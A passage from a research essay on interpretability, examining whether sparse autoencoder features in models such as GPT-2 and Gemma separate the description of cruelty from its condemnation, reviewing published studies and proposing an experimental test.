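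| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 21717 | 24,576 | words related to causing harm or death | joy, spree, switch | 0.048% |
| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 26759 | 49,152 | instances of being subjected to various forms of treatment | humiliating, excruciating, brutal, harsh | 0.038% |
| Doubtful label | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 265 | 768 | statements about physical abuse | selves, self, personally | 3.208% |
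| Doubtful label | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 576 | 1,536 | instances of physical or violent actions | lieu, accordance, spite | 1.680% |
| Doubtful label | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 11 | 1,536 | negative words or phrases | lot, plethora, bunch | 1.696% |
| Doubtful label | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 648 | 1,536 | words related to negative criticism or controversy | -orescence, -ickr, -uffy | 2.345% |
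| Doubtful label | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 787 | 24,576 | words related to negative or harmful actions | -aging, -agement, -aged | 0.063% |

### Specific features

The GPT-2 cruelty features promote more varied words than the Gemma 2 9B feature, which promotes near-synonyms. Their lists include words for what happens to a victim, such as "inflicted" and "torment", and words that condemn it, such as "injustice" and "inhuman". We would expect roughly this from a fused feature, but the lists for layers 1 and 2 are weak evidence because those layers are so far from the output. The layer 2 list also contains "irony", presumably because of the phrase "cruel irony", which doesn't accuse anyone of cruelty.

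The generosity feature at layer 0 comes from a dictionary trained on activations from before GPT-2's first layer. These activations contain only the token and its position, so the feature can't distinguish a generous donor from a generous slice of cake. It represents the word and its relatives rather than the concept. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the words the feature promotes are mostly those whose vectors resemble the one for "generous". They include "lavish", which has a similar descriptive meaning but expresses less praise, and "forgiving" and "thoughtful", which express similar praise but have nothing to do with giving. The vector for "generous" therefore seems to reflect both description and praise before the model has done any computation, though the same pattern could arise just from which words tend to occur in similar sentences.

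By layer 7, the model's activations can include information from context. The kindness and generosity feature at this layer fires about five times as often as the one at layer 0, and it promotes "gift", "gifts" and "giving" as well as "generous", "gracious" and "compassionate". It is the best candidate in the table for a feature that combines description with praise. However, a feature that fires on "generous" would promote "gift" because people often write "a generous gift", so the promoted words don't show whether the direction itself represents both description and praise.

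### General features for bad traits

The GPT-2 feature at layer 10 promotes words for vices, such as "narcissistic", "greedy", "cowardly" and "selfish", but also "lazy" and "incompetent". The similar feature at layer 11 promotes "immature" and "ignorant". Incompetence is not usually a moral fault, so these features seem to represent faults in people rather than moral badness, and they may not fire on tax fraud or a cruel law. No form of "cruel" is among the ten tokens that either feature promotes most, so we can't tell from the lists whether the features fire on cruelty.

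The insults feature at layer 0 is even further from morality. Nearly all of its words, such as "pathetic", "worthless" and "laughable", express contempt without naming a vice. The main exception is "hypocritical". The Gemma 2B feature is less general than its label suggests, because its words all concern self-regard. They include "ego" and "pride", which aren't always criticisms, so their shared meaning is at least partly descriptive.

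In the toy model of vices, specific features replace general ones as the dictionary grows. The entries come from separate layers, so they can't be used to test this, but they show that dictionary size alone doesn't determine how general a feature is. The arrogance feature at layer 2 and the general features at layers 10 and 11 all come from dictionaries of 24,576 features. Each of those dictionaries may contain both general and specific features.

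Neuronpedia also lists the ten tokens that each feature suppresses most. For the vice features, none of these are words of praise. The layer 10 feature's list includes "atform", "GOODMAN" and "nesday", and the Gemma 2 9B cruelty feature's includes "fidget", "Libra" and "macaroni". This is some evidence that the features don't point towards one end of a single scale from bad to good, since we might expect such features to suppress praise. The evidence is stronger for layers 10 and 11, the last two of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, because they affect the output fairly directly. But ten tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and words of praise could be a little further down the list.

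### Topic features and opposite valence

The animal welfare feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes "cruelty" (1.05) and "humane" (0.71). In GPT-2, the corresponding scores at layer 8 are 0.75 and 0.73. The two words express opposite judgments, so these features probably respond to how people treat animals, whether well or badly. A passage about the Humane Society and one about a neglected horse could both activate them.

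A topic feature covers humane treatment as well as cruelty, so it doesn't fit Hare's analysis, which separates description from condemnation and requires a description that applies to exactly the cruel acts. Elstein and Hurka's partly specified description fits better, since it could apply to anything that has to do with suffering. But these features seem to be mostly about animals, so they would presumably miss a cruel remark to a friend. The Gemma feature also promotes "atrocities" and "inhuman", so its direction may still lean towards condemnation.

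The Gemma feature is also broader than its label. It fires on about one token in 230, almost exactly the average for its dictionary and far more often than people write about animal welfare. The label probably describes only the passages where the feature fires most strongly.

### One layer at several dictionary sizes

The other comparisons differ in model and layer as well as dictionary size. The best public set for isolating the effect of size is Joseph Bloom's *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*, a series of eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all trained on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues used these dictionaries for stitching. Much larger public dictionaries exist, including one with 1,048,576 features for Gemma 2 2B, but Bloom's series has the advantage that L0 hardly changes from 3,072 features upwards.

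The clearest link between dictionaries of different sizes is between two features for character traits, one in the dictionary of 1,536 features and one in the dictionary of 3,072. They share five of their ten most promoted tokens ("-fulness", "-lessness", "-iness", "-worthiness" and "-uality") and two of their ten most suppressed ones. Both directions also have their largest component, 0.16, along the same axis of the activation space, but this is weaker evidence of a match than the shared tokens, because it adds only about 0.026 to their cosine similarity.

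The density of this trait feature falls from 2.77% to 1.50%, in line with the average density, which falls from 2.57% to 1.38%. The average has to fall by about half because the number of features doubles while L0 stays about the same. The trait feature is about 8% above average in both dictionaries, so the fall in its density is not evidence of a split or of anything specific to character traits.

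Neither version separates good traits from bad ones. The label for the smaller dictionary's feature includes "positive character traits", but "selflessness" and "ruthlessness" both end in "-lessness". The feature may respond to nouns for any trait, good or bad, or just to the beginnings of long abstract nouns.

Violence is harder to trace. The dictionary of 1,536 features has a very general feature that promotes "disease", "violence", "corruption" and "theft" and fires on about one token in 24. It is the table's closest match to a feature for bad things in general, although disease is bad without being morally wrong. The features in the dictionaries of 6,144 and 12,288 promote words about bodies. Both promote "stretched" and "clenched", but they share none of their most suppressed tokens or three largest components, so the second may not descend from the first. The one at 6,144 also promotes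 "gently" and "zipper", which suggests that it responds to any physical contact, not just assault.

The dictionary with 24,576 features has at least three for violence or killing, which seem to differ mainly in which words come next. One promotes words for possible victims, such as "minorities" and "civilians". Another promotes words for defenceless targets, and the third promotes continuations of "kill", as in "killjoy" and "killing spree". None of these differences separates what happened from how bad it was. In the dictionary with 49,152 features, the feature closest to cruelty promotes "humiliating", "excruciating" and "brutal", but also "firsthand", "gunfire" and "intense". It probably responds to phrases such as "subjected to", which can introduce almost anything unpleasant.

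A limited search of the labels in Bloom's series found no feature for cruelty or generosity at any size, but such features probably exist. The animal cruelty feature at layer 8 comes from a separate dictionary that also has 24,576 features, and when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other. The corresponding feature in Bloom's series may have a poor label. Finding it and following it across sizes would require comparing the features' directions instead of their labels.

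### Labels and promoted words

A feature's promoted words are the words it makes more likely to come next, which may differ from the words it fires on. For example, a feature for "negative characteristics or behaviors" promotes "-ly", "-ness", "streak" and "tendencies", which we would expect after "cruel", as in "cruelly" or "a cruel streak". A feature that fires on "cruel" might therefore promote no words for cruelty, and a feature that promotes "cruel" might fire on the words that come before it.

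Sometimes the list of words a feature promotes exposes a bad label. The feature labelled "instances of physical or violent actions" promotes "lieu", "accordance" and "spite", which often follow "in". The one labelled "negative words or phrases" promotes "lot", "plethora" and "bunch", which follow "a". Other features track spelling, like the Gemma 2 feature for words that begin with "cr". The "negative criticism" feature promotes endings that complete words like "Flickr" and "fluffy", and the "harmful actions" feature promotes "-aging" and "-agement". In a sample of 21 features from Bloom's series with labels about violence, wrongdoing, criticism or character, about half promote words with no obvious connection to the label. The sample came from searching for such labels, so this is not an error rate for the whole series, but anyone who searches for moral features by label will have the same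 problem.

In other cases the list of promoted tokens is uninformative. A Gemma 2 2B feature labeled as kindness and compassion, from a dictionary of 65,536 features at layer 13, most strongly promotes a comma and "setup", with scores of only 0.43. A feature labeled as mistreatment or neglect of animals in the older Gemma 2B promotes fragments of computer code. These labels could still be right, since both features are several layers away from the output. Newer dictionaries don't necessarily have better entries. One feature in a dictionary of about 262,000 for Gemma 3 12B is labeled "Discover Weekly, compassion", promotes fragments in several scripts, and fired on fewer than about 600 of 122 million tokens.

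The labelling method explains some of the errors. Most of the labels in the table come from a method that Neuronpedia calls "oai_token-act-pair", which appears to give the labelling model a list of tokens, each paired with its activation. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models have difficulty with this older format, and got better results by marking the most active tokens within the text.

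Choi and colleagues studied individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B rather than dictionary features, but one of their examples shows that a label can describe a meaning when the neuron mainly responds to spelling. A language model described one neuron both as "mentions of stability, reliability" and as a list of word fragments such as "ab" and "stab". Another model then used each description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on new text. The correlation with the neuron's real activity was 0.08 for the first description and 0.86 for the second. When descriptions were selected by this kind of test, machine-written ones scored slightly better on average than human ones (0.61 against 0.55), so the use of a machine to write labels doesn't fully explain the problem.

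A label that scores well in testing may still wrongly imply that the feature represents a moral evaluation. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores a label by whether a language model can use it to tell passages that activate the feature from randomly chosen ones. Random passages rarely mention suffering or cruelty, so the label "cruelty" would score well for a feature that represents cruelty, but also for one that responds to any severe suffering, including a patient's pain during a necessary operation. To tell these features apart, the test would need passages in which someone causes severe pain and nobody condemns it.

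## What have experiments on moral, emotional and sentiment features found?

No published experiment appears to track the features for a thick concept across dictionaries of several sizes trained on the same layer of the same model. The closest work on moral concepts uses a single dictionary size per model, the closest work on dictionary size is about product reviews, and the largest studies of emotions don't use SAEs.

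### Moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They began with 1,325 single-sentence scenarios. Each belongs to one of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) or to a sixth category, social norms, which covers breaches of convention. Wearing pyjamas to a job interview, for example, breaks a convention but isn't usually a moral wrong.

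For each foundation and layer, Yu and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors at the end of that foundation's scenarios and subtracted the average for the social norms scenarios. This gives a dense direction, meaning one computed directly from activations rather than taken from an SAE. For the four models with public SAEs, they selected the ten features at each sampled layer whose directions were most similar to the foundation's direction, and had GPT-5.1 label them from web text. Three of these models had dictionaries of about 131,000 features and the fourth had one of 32,768, so the results can't show how a feature changes with dictionary size.

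In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the care features included groups for physical suffering and for emotional distress. These groups seem to separate different kinds of cases. Kicking a dog causes physical suffering and leaving a friend off a guest list causes emotional distress, and both can be cruel. Neither label includes condemnation. But nobody observed a broader feature splitting into these two, and the examples Yu and colleagues give come from layers 23 and 19, which have separate dictionaries.

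Many of the other labels describe topics. The care features in the base version of Llama include one for early childhood and one for safety policy, and the authority features in the instruction-tuned version include one for government regulation. The instructions to GPT-5.1 also defined care to include cruelty and violence as well as kindness. A "care feature" may therefore respond to how people treat one another, well or badly, much like the animal welfare features on Neuronpedia. The best candidate for a feature that includes an evaluation is one from Qwen2.5 7B. The feature's label is about bullying and coercion, and Yu and colleagues describe it as tracking the condemnation of harm. But people who write about bullying usually condemn it, so the feature might respond to the bullying, the condemnation or both.

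The comparison with social norms makes it even harder to learn about evaluation from these features. Both kinds of scenario describe someone doing something they shouldn't, and subtracting one average from the other removes whatever they share, which probably includes much of the disapproval. Suppose a scenario about cruelty has the vector **d** + **v**, as in the toy model, and a breach of convention has **s** + **v**, where **s** is another perpendicular unit vector for the kind of breach. If the two acts are equally bad, the badness component **v** cancels, and the difference is **d** − **s**. A general badness feature would then have no similarity to the care direction, so the search would miss it even if it fired strongly on cruelty.

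Cruelty is usually worse than a breach of etiquette, though, so the difference between their vectors should still include some badness. If the cruel act is twice as bad, its vector is **d** + 2**v** and the difference is **d** − **s** + **v**. The table shows how similar three possible features would be to the care direction in each case.

| Direction of the feature | Both acts equally bad | Cruel act twice as bad |
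|---|---|---|
| Suffering alone (**d**) | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Badness alone (**v**) | 0 | 0.58 |
| Fused (**d** + **v**) | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The search tends to return a purely descriptive feature in the first case and a fused one in the second. So the kind of feature it returns depends both on what the dictionary contains and on how much worse the moral violations are in the model's representation.

Yu and colleagues checked the sentiment of their scenarios with VADER, which scores text by looking up its words in a lexicon. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was −0.07 for care, −0.19 for authority, +0.21 for loyalty and +0.01 for social norms. They conclude that the foundation directions probably don't all reflect a single negative direction, which seems right. But VADER measures the tone of the words rather than how bad the act is. A sentence about a boy who pulls the legs off a frog contains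 hardly any negative words, and the loyalty scenarios scored as mildly positive even though scenarios of this kind describe disloyal acts.

The subtraction also weakens Yu and colleagues' larger claim that the separate directions for the five foundations support moral pluralism over the view that all moral judgment comes down to harm. Suppose every foundation had a vector **v** + **d**ᵢ, where **v** is the same badness in each. Subtracting a comparison group that also contains **v** would still leave five distinct directions, so the result is compatible with a large badness component that all the foundations share. The directions were also only modestly successful on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Across the base models, the median AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, even at the layers with the clearest separation.

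The strongest results in the study come from steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. Yu and colleagues gave the steered models a moral questionnaire and measured how quickly each foundation's scores changed as they added more of its direction. They compared the dense direction with the sum of the ten SAE features' directions, rescaled to length one. The sum had the larger effect in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, although they tested each direction at its own best layer.

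This is good evidence that the features' directions affect how a model answers moral questions. We can learn little from it about whether description and evaluation have separate features, because the sum of ten directions is a single dense direction. Five descriptive features and five evaluative ones could have the same sum as ten features that each combine description and evaluation. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to steer with one feature at a time and check whether any of them changes the model's judgment of an act without changing its account of what happened.

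### Product categories and sentiment

The spurious correlation removal test in SAEBench comes closest to measuring separation at several dictionary sizes. Karvonen and colleagues apply it to two collections of text. In one, a set of Amazon reviews, the aim is to remove sentiment while keeping the product category. The test uses four pairs of categories, such as books and CDs, or pet supplies and office products. A reviewer who criticizes a toy both describes and judges it, so removing the sentiment while keeping the category is a little like removing the condemnation from "cruel" while keeping the description.

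For books and CDs, the test could work as follows:

1. Select reviews so that category and sentiment always go together, with only positive reviews of books and only negative reviews of CDs.
2. Train a linear classifier on these reviews to tell the two categories apart. It will learn to use sentiment as well as category.
3. Find the SAE features that matter most to a second classifier, trained to detect sentiment, and set a fixed number of them to zero. The main results use 20.
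4. Test the first classifier on a balanced set that includes negative reviews of books and positive reviews of CDs.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy of telling the categories apart, and *A*(best) is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on category. For example, if the removal raises accuracy from 60% to 74% and the best classifier reaches 95%, the score is 0.4.

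A dictionary with separate features for sentiment should score better than one with fused features such as "praise for a book", because removing fused features also removes information about the product's category. But a dictionary can also score low because it divides sentiment among more features than the test removes, even if none of them contains information about the product.

Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. With a fixed number of features removed, the score fell as the dictionary grew for most designs, except the Matryoshka design, whose score generally improved. The score also fell with size in public dictionaries for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, with 16,000 to a million features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025)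 also reports that the Matryoshka design scores better and holds up better as dictionaries grow, but it used the same test, so this is not independent confirmation.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the decline. They considered a simpler explanation, that removing 20 features changes a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary, but write that the decline persists when they vary the number removed. It's unclear how general the decline is, because the caption of the relevant chart lists both the basic ReLU design and Matryoshka as improving with size. The Matryoshka advantage didn't appear in the much smaller Pythia-160m, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less robustly.

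This decline might have little to do with sentiment, because the reported trends combine the sentiment data with a collection of short biographies, where the attribute to remove is gender and the one to keep is profession. The decline does seem to fit the toy models, since larger ordinary dictionaries can lower their loss by fusing attributes.

Product reviews are also an easier case than cruelty. Category and sentiment are correlated only because of how the researchers selected the reviews, which they did after the SAE was trained. In ordinary text, people both praise and criticize books and CDs. With cruelty, the description and the condemnation already go together in the training text. A dictionary could therefore do very well on the reviews and still have a fused feature for cruelty.

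A more basic problem is that the test itself may be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, which he co-authored, and recommends against using this test at all. In one part of the audit, he ran the test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. When the test removed 10 features, the average score was 0.174, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be meaningful. When it removed 500, the average was 0.351 and the minimum meaningful difference was 0.086.

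Chanin then used artificial data in which the underlying features are known. He built an ideal dictionary whose features exactly matched the most common underlying ones. With 10 features removed, it scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Across these SAEs, the correlation between the score and how well the SAE recovered the underlying features was +0.65 with 10 features removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. For two of four SAEs trained on Gemma 2, the score fell during training with 10 features removed. Chanin didn't examine how dictionary size affects the score, so the decline that SAEBench found may be real. But it is not good evidence that larger dictionaries fuse description with evaluation.

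A simpler test, sparse probing, measures how well one feature or a small group of them can predict an attribute such as sentiment. Chanin found that a version with 113 datasets was the most reliable of the measures he audited. Leask and colleagues ran this kind of test on their GPT-2 dictionaries with eight datasets and found no simple relation between dictionary size and accuracy, because the pattern varied across datasets. Even a clear trend would show only whether some feature tracks the attribute. A feature could predict sentiment well and still carry a good deal of information about what the reviewer bought.

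SAEBench gives some indirect support for the idea that tight sparsity fuses attributes. One of its tests, RAVEL, checks whether a researcher can change one fact about an entity without changing others, such as by making a model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French. SAEs did better on this test at high L0, often above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a lower L0 forces several concepts into one feature, which the toy models also predict. The combined RAVEL score varied very little between seeds in Chanin's audit, although he couldn't check it against known underlying features. RAVEL also tests facts about cities and Nobel laureates rather than evaluations.

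### Emotions and valence

Emotion words also combine a description with something positive or negative. "Grief", for example, describes an unpleasant response to loss. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 such words. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, averaged the activations over each word's stories, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The resulting 171 vectors are dense directions, not SAE features.

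The first principal component of these vectors, the direction along which they differ most, accounts for 26% of their variance. It corresponds closely to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. For the 45 emotions that a human study had also rated, a vector's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.81 with people's valence ratings. The second component accounts for 15% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, the intensity of the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that a simple model of word meanings might show something similar.

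Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found much the same in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, using real text labelled with 27 emotions instead of generated stories. In Llama, the first component alone correlated at up to 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings of the emotion words. The researchers then fitted a valence direction to several components. The positions of 44,728 English words along this direction correlated at 0.71 with human valence ratings, compared with only 0.23 in the equivalent test for arousal. Valence therefore seems to be a fairly general property of how these models represent words, not just emotion words.

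These results make it more plausible that models have a shared evaluative direction like **v** in the toy model, but they don't show that an SAE would have a feature for it. We can estimate how much valence each emotion vector contains from the first component's share of the variance. Because the vectors average to zero, this share equals their average squared cosine similarity with the component, with longer vectors given more weight. A share of 26% implies a typical similarity of √0.26, or about 0.51. As with the ten fused vices, an SAE could have one feature for each emotion, each pointing partly along the valence direction, and no feature for valence alone.

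Valence also differs from the evaluation in a thick moral concept. A torturer's delight is pleasant but bad, and guilt is unpleasant but may be what someone ought to feel. The two are especially hard to separate for cruelty, because its description already involves something unpleasant. "Pain" and "cruel" presumably both lie towards the negative end of the valence direction, yet a careful dentist can cause pain without doing anything wrong. An experiment that measured only valence would not distinguish the two evaluations in Elstein and Hurka's analysis, the badness of what happens to the victim and the badness of the act.

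Results may also depend on which layer is studied. Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements in which someone feels an emotion with statements in which they don't. In early layers, the emotion's vector was about equally active at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, its activity at that word had dropped to nearly zero for the negated statement. If the condemnation in "cruel" behaves the same way, it should be present in early layers almost every time the word occurs, even in the rules of a role-playing game, and only later layers would distinguish neutral uses from condemning ones. We should then expect more fusion in early layers.

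*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) uses SAEs to look for the mechanisms models use to infer emotions. A much smaller, informal experiment on Gemma 3 1B trained an SAE with 2,304 features on 14,252 tokens from 24 generated stories, two for each of 12 emotions. It seemed to find perfect separation, because the cosine similarity between any two emotions was exactly zero when the analysis was limited to features exclusive to each emotion.

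However, this follows from how the features were selected. If a feature counts as exclusive to anger only when no other emotion activates it, the lists for anger and grief can't share features. With four features, the activations might be (3, 2, 0, 0) for anger and (0, 0, 1, 4) for grief, and the similarity of two such lists is zero whatever the nonzero values are. Before the selection, the similarities between emotions were between 0.95 and 0.99, so the emotions mostly activated the same features. With only two stories per emotion, an exclusive feature might also respond to a character or setting that appeared in one of them. The selection also rules out any general feature for valence, because a feature for unpleasantness would fire on both anger and grief.

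## How can one test whether a feature for cruelty has separable parts?

If a cruelty feature is fused, we could try to break its direction into parts. Leask and colleagues have a tool for this, which they call a meta-SAE. An ordinary SAE learns from activation vectors, but a meta-SAE learns from the feature directions of a finished SAE. It approximates each one as a weighted sum of a few directions from a smaller dictionary:

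$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j g_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, **m**ⱼ is the direction of meta-feature *j*, and *g*ᵢⱼ is the non-negative amount of meta-feature *j* in feature *i*. The meta-SAE takes no text as input.

### What a meta-SAE finds

Leask and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 Small dictionary. The autoencoder had 2,304 meta-features and used about four of them for each feature. Because this is very few training examples for an autoencoder, they trained on the full set 2,000 times.

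A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A feature for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, references to Ireland, and words that start with R. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

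Not all of these are parts of the concept. The capital E comes from the spelling of Einstein's name, and Californian cities presumably appear because Android's developer is in California. A meta-feature for badness in the decomposition of cruelty would be similarly ambiguous. It could appear because badness is part of the meaning of "cruel" or, if Väyrynen is right, because condemnation merely accompanies the word.

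In one of two checks on the quality of the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's meta-features and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, which makes the test fairly easy. A label like "violence" would probably be enough to distinguish a feature for cruelty from features for unrelated things such as rugby and Android.

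Replacing the meta-features' directions with the most similar ones from ordinary SAEs and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the feature directions, so each feature's list of parts leaves out much of what makes the feature distinctive.

The cleanest result would be a cruelty direction that contains equal amounts of two meta-features, suffering and badness. The badness meta-feature should also be part of the features for greed and cowardice, and the suffering one part of those for surgery and injury. The meta-SAE has only about one meta-feature for every 21 features, so it has to represent mainly directions that many features share. Anything specific to cruelty, such as wanting someone to suffer for its own sake, could easily end up in the unexplained remainder. Inseparabilists might see that remainder as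 what the parts fail to capture, and separabilists as a piece of the description that the meta-SAE had no room for.

A meta-SAE could also just undo a split by case. Suppose the large dictionary has 30 features for kinds of cruelty, each fused. They all share **d** + **v**, the sum of the suffering and badness directions, so the meta-SAE can represent them with one fused meta-feature for cruelty and others for war, animals, children and so on. This would be a good decomposition, but it would not separate the description from the condemnation.

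### The meta-dictionary has a size too

One objection is that the result depends on the size of the meta-SAE's dictionary, which someone has to choose. If there is a meta-feature for every feature, cruelty can have a single part, itself. If there are very few meta-features, cruelty might be no more than "something negative". Leask and colleagues chose a meta-dictionary about 5% as large as the original, and *MetaSAEs* uses about 9%. Neither number comes from a theory of how many parts a concept should have. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods don't identify the basic units or determine which dictionary size to use.

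The meta-features closely resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 features, so the parts aren't just a product of the second round of training. However, that dictionary is nearly the same size as the meta-SAE's, so this resemblance doesn't answer the objection about dictionary size. It also suggests that if a small ordinary dictionary has a fused cruelty feature, a meta-SAE of similar size will have one too.

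A better reply is to decompose features in the opposite direction as well. Peng and colleagues treat the features of their largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, as stand-ins for basic units, and write the features of smaller dictionaries as weighted sums of them. In their dictionary of about 4,000 features, one feature fires on both mathematical transformations and questions about Autobots. Its components include separate features for the *Transformers* franchise, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. Here the compound feature is in the small dictionary, not in the large one as in the Einstein case.

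Decomposing in both directions would tell us more about cruelty than either method alone. For example, if the small dictionary's cruelty feature is the sum of the large dictionary's features for suffering and badness, and the large dictionary has no single feature that combines them, then enlarging the dictionary has separated the parts. But the large dictionary's size, 131,072, is also a choice, and Peng and colleagues call these results illustrative.

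Penalizing compound features during training doesn't avoid the choice either. *MetaSAEs* does this for GPT-2 Large by training the two autoencoders together. At the best setting, the tendency of features to fire together fell by 7.5% on average, and a score for how well labels fit features rose by 7.6%, although only 51.6% of individual features improved. With a stronger penalty, features fired together more than before, and the reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%. The paper attributes this to the penalty pushing directions apart even when they share something real. The badness common to cruelty and greed could be an example.

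Most of the improved features that the paper describes also come from splitting a feature by the cases it covers. For example, one feature for the word "too" became two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too". A cruelty feature might similarly split into one for cruel people and one for cruel twists of fate.

### A proposed test

One can't determine whether two features are components of cruelty from their directions alone, so one also has to check when they fire. The rest of this section proposes a test that nobody has carried out in published work. It uses dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer of the same model, each at several values of L0.

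L0 has to vary separately because a dictionary can fuse features just because too few are active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a toy experiment with five underlying features, an average of two active at a time, in which one feature was correlated with each of the other four. The SAE started at the correct solution but could have only 1.8 active features. The other four features each took in some of the correlated one and nothing of one another. If the correlated feature is badness and the other four are descriptions of vices, the same process would produce four fused vices from a model that represents the parts separately.

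The same work suggests detecting the problem by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of feature directions. In toy models, this average is lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it rises sharply when L0 falls below about 200, roughly where simple classifiers that use the features work best. The measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one. A fused cruelty feature at an L0 of 10 would therefore be very weak evidence about whether its parts are separable, while one that persists at 200 would be more informative.

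The next step is to find the features in each larger dictionary that could have come from the small dictionary's cruelty feature. Peng and colleagues match features across dictionary sizes by the cosine similarity of their directions and the correlation between their activations. They use a threshold of 0.7 for both and allow each feature only one partner. This method is sensible for finding features that stay the same, but it would miss a split by component, in which one feature has two successors.

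The correlation threshold would also exclude a good badness feature. With the invented frequencies used earlier to compare description lengths, badness fires in 95% of the cases where cruelty does, but the correlation between whether the two features fire is only 0.30 because badness also fires on so much else. If badness fired in every case where cruelty did, the correlation would still be only 0.31.

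A better measure is the share of the old feature's tokens on which the candidate also fires, which is 95% here. The search should also include candidates with fairly low cosine similarity. Leask and colleagues found that cosine similarity predicts similarity of firing well when it is above 0.5, but the evaluative part of a mostly descriptive feature could fall below that.

### Sentences that pull description and condemnation apart

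Description and condemnation nearly always occur together in ordinary writing about cruelty, so the test needs sentences that contain only one of them.

| Type of sentence | Invented example | Description of cruelty | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemned cruelty | "The prisoners hated the guard, who was cruel" | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral legal use | "Section 4 lists the factors that make a penalty cruel" | Yes | Little or none |
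| Approving use | "Fans loved the comedian's impressions because they were so cruel" | Yes | No, praise instead |
| Quotation | "The senator's opponents called the plan 'cruel'" | Reported | Someone else's |
| Condemnation without cruelty | "The clients despised their accountant, who was a fraud" | No | Yes |
| Suffering without condemnation | "The dentist drilled carefully, but the patient was in pain" | Suffering only | No |

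The important word comes at or near the end of each test sentence because a language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "cruel" can't reflect a disclaimer that comes later. Some sentences should also describe cruelty without using the word, as in the story of the boy and the frog, since otherwise the test might only measure a response to the word itself.

Human raters should score each sentence for description and for condemnation, because uses that seem neutral may not be. A law that bans cruel punishment, for example, presumably exists because people think such punishment is bad. The sentences also need to vary in genre. If all the neutral uses come from legal texts, a feature that doesn't activate on them may simply not respond to legal language. This risk is serious because wording had a larger effect than meaning in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*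 (2026), a study of Gemma 3's features.

Before looking at any features, researchers should check that the activations distinguish the two parts. They could find a direction that separates fraud from an honest mistake that costs just as much, which should isolate blame from mere unpleasantness. They could then test whether the same direction separates condemning uses of "cruel" from neutral ones. If neither this direction nor any other simple classifier can separate them, the layer probably doesn't contain the distinction, and the dictionary's failure to find it wouldn't show a flaw in the dictionary.

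### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a dictionary of 16,000 features has a cruelty feature, A, and a dictionary of 256,000 features with the same L0 has two features that might replace it, B and C. For each type of sentence, the table shows how many out of 100 each feature fires on.

| Sentences | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemned cruelty | 95 | 93 | 88 |
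| Neutral uses of "cruel" | 71 | 90 | 12 |
| Condemnation without cruelty | 9 | 4 | 85 |

B seems to respond to the description and C to the condemnation. They fire together on 82 of the 100 sentences about condemned cruelty, so they don't represent two separate kinds of cruelty. If C had fired on 3 cases of fraud instead of 85, it would have been a feature for condemned cruelty, which still combines description and condemnation. If it had fired on 85 cases of fraud but only 8 of condemned cruelty, absorption would be the likely explanation.

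We can calculate a separation score by taking the lowest firing rate among cases where the features should fire (82 for both on condemned cruelty, 90 for B on neutral uses, 85 for C on fraud) and subtracting the highest among cases where they shouldn't (12 for C on neutral uses, 4 for B on fraud). This gives 82 − 12 = 70. The researchers should choose B and C using one set of sentences and calculate the score on another, because a larger dictionary has far more pairs that could score well by chance. They should also check whether the small dictionary has a match for C, because if it does, enlarging the dictionary didn't create C.

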